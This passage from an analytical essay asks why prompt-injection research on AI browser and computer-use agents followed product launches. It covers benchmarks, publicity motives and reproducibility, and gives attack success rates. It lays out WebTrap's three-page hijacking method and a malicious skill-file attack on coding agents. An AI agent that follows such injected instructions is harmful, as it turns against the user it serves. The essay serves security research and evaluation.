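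A better test would compare two agents that run on the same model but reach the public months apart. The model is the more likely cause if attacks on both agents begin when it comes out, and the products are more likely if attacks on each agent begin when that agent becomes popular. The retirement of Atlas in 2026 allows a similar test. Research on its particular features should fade if products drive the work, while attacks on the models it used should continue.

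### Cheap experiments

Researchers also had better tools. WebArena, a set of working imitation websites, appeared in 2023, and VisualWebArena and OSWorld followed in 2024, before the first computer-use launch. A team could now test an attack without building a website or risking a real person's account. Saban ran 100 automated attack attempts on two leading models for about $10.

If new test environments were the main cause, papers should cluster after the release of one, reuse its tasks and have little to do with any product. WebTrap fits that description. Liu and colleagues built it by extending WASP and InjecAgent and took their attackers' goals from those tests.

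Tests that are easy to run also influence which attacks researchers study. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared nine prompt injection benchmarks with six attacks on real products. It described each attack along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the text, whether the attack waits for a certain condition and whether it changes the agent's memory. Most benchmarks covered only a small part of the possible range, and even all nine together missed 13% of the possible pairs of properties.

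When the researchers modified 40 office cases from AgentDojo to cover other properties, they found successful attacks that the original cases had missed. A new product's memory, connected accounts or approval rules may create combinations that no existing test covers, so the product can prompt research that an existing benchmark would not. The attack on Operator's typing is an example. A paper that only reruns AgentDojo on a newer model could have appeared without any launch.

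### Publicity and money

Many of the people who attacked these products had something to gain, because they worked for security firms or for Brave, a rival browser maker. A flaw in a famous new browser attracts more readers than the same flaw in an academic agent, so a firm has good reason to test the browser first and publish while people are still talking about it.

This is probably one way a launch leads to research, so it is only partly a rival explanation. It accounts well for the speed of the first attacks and for the number of demonstrations without success rates, since one dramatic example is enough for a headline. It accounts less well for the academic papers. It also doesn't mean the findings were false, since makers fixed many of the flaws.

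Publicity should draw researchers to any widely used AI product, not just those that operate a browser. Damianakis and Psounis list three confirmed exploits as signs that prompt injection worked outside the laboratory. One was an account takeover in an agentic browser. The other two affected the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. So the attacks on browsers were part of a wider rush to attack AI products with access to private data or code.

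One could separate publicity from scientific interest by comparing what firms and universities published about products that were equally new but had very different numbers of users. If firms ignored the obscure product and universities didn't, publicity would be the better explanation for the firms' choices. Discovery dates would also help, because if a firm found a flaw early but waited for a busy news week to publish it, publicity affected when the firm published, not what it studied.

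The makers also have commercial motives. Anthropic noted in its letter that large companies want security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. That gives makers a reason to pay for research and publish good results, and perhaps to publish bad ones more slowly.

### Do the published attacks still work?

A launch can prompt a burst of papers that soon go out of date. Saban tested this with a benchmark of 793 runs on eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. The benchmark has 24 tasks that take 4 to 12 actions each, and 56 handwritten attacks, some based on descriptions in earlier papers.

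Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks on the longer tasks succeeded. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

which is 2.6% for 140 attempts. Saban left out 18 other runs, mostly of a banking task in which the correct balance had changed partway through the experiment. Two of those had counted as successful attacks.

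The resistance seems to come from the models' training. In 24 runs, Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack under four sets of standing instructions, including one that told it to follow any instructions it saw on the page. But 140 is much smaller than 793. Most of the other runs were short tasks on two older models, where about 6.5% of attacks succeeded, usually by persuading the agent that it had already finished.

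Saban also checked whether other researchers could repeat the results of six well-known papers, whose headline success rates ranged from 25% to 98%. According to Saban, four of the papers had not released the exact text of their attacks and had tested models that were no longer available, but Saban's own table lists some of the tested models as still available for three of those four. The headline rates also measured different things. WASP's 58.3% was the share of agents that began to follow the attacker, while between 0% and 17% completed the attacker's goal.

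When a company retires a model, the attack success rates measured on it lose much of their practical value, and researchers have a reason to run the same attacks on its replacement. Papers can therefore appear soon after a model release even when nobody has launched a new kind of agent.

A failed imitation doesn't prove that the original attack would fail. Saban suspects that the published rates depended on automated searches, which find odd wording that models haven't learned to refuse. The $10 experiment tested a simple search of this kind, which also failed every time. But the experiment tried each attack at most five times per task, so it is weak evidence about attackers with more resources, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

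Other agents remain easier to hijack. WebTrap spreads its attack over three pages:

1. The first page suggests a detour that seems to help with the user's task.
2. The second presents an extra job as something the agent must do before it can continue.
3. The third asks for the harmful action, then sends the agent back to finish the user's task.

On the longest tasks, the attack worked 67% of the time on an imitation of the programming site GitLab and 78% on an imitation of Reddit. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. Liu and colleagues simplified the attacker's part of each site so that an agent wouldn't look safe just because it was too clumsy to carry out the attack. Every defence that clearly weakened the attack also made the agent fail more of its ordinary tasks.

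The models that resisted Saban's web attacks were vulnerable when they worked as coding agents and loaded a malicious skill file (a document of instructions for a task). The best handwritten attack succeeded in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Saban argues that companies have trained their models mainly against browser attacks because researchers have tested those most.

That may be true, but the comparison is imperfect. A skill file is meant to give the agent instructions, so the agent has more reason to follow it than a comment on a web page. The two tests also used different tasks and scored success differently.

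Results for Claude Opus 4.6 from about the same time show the opposite. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. On a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th. Coding agents are therefore not always the more vulnerable target, and a model's success in one browser test is a poor guide to its performance when it operates a whole screen.
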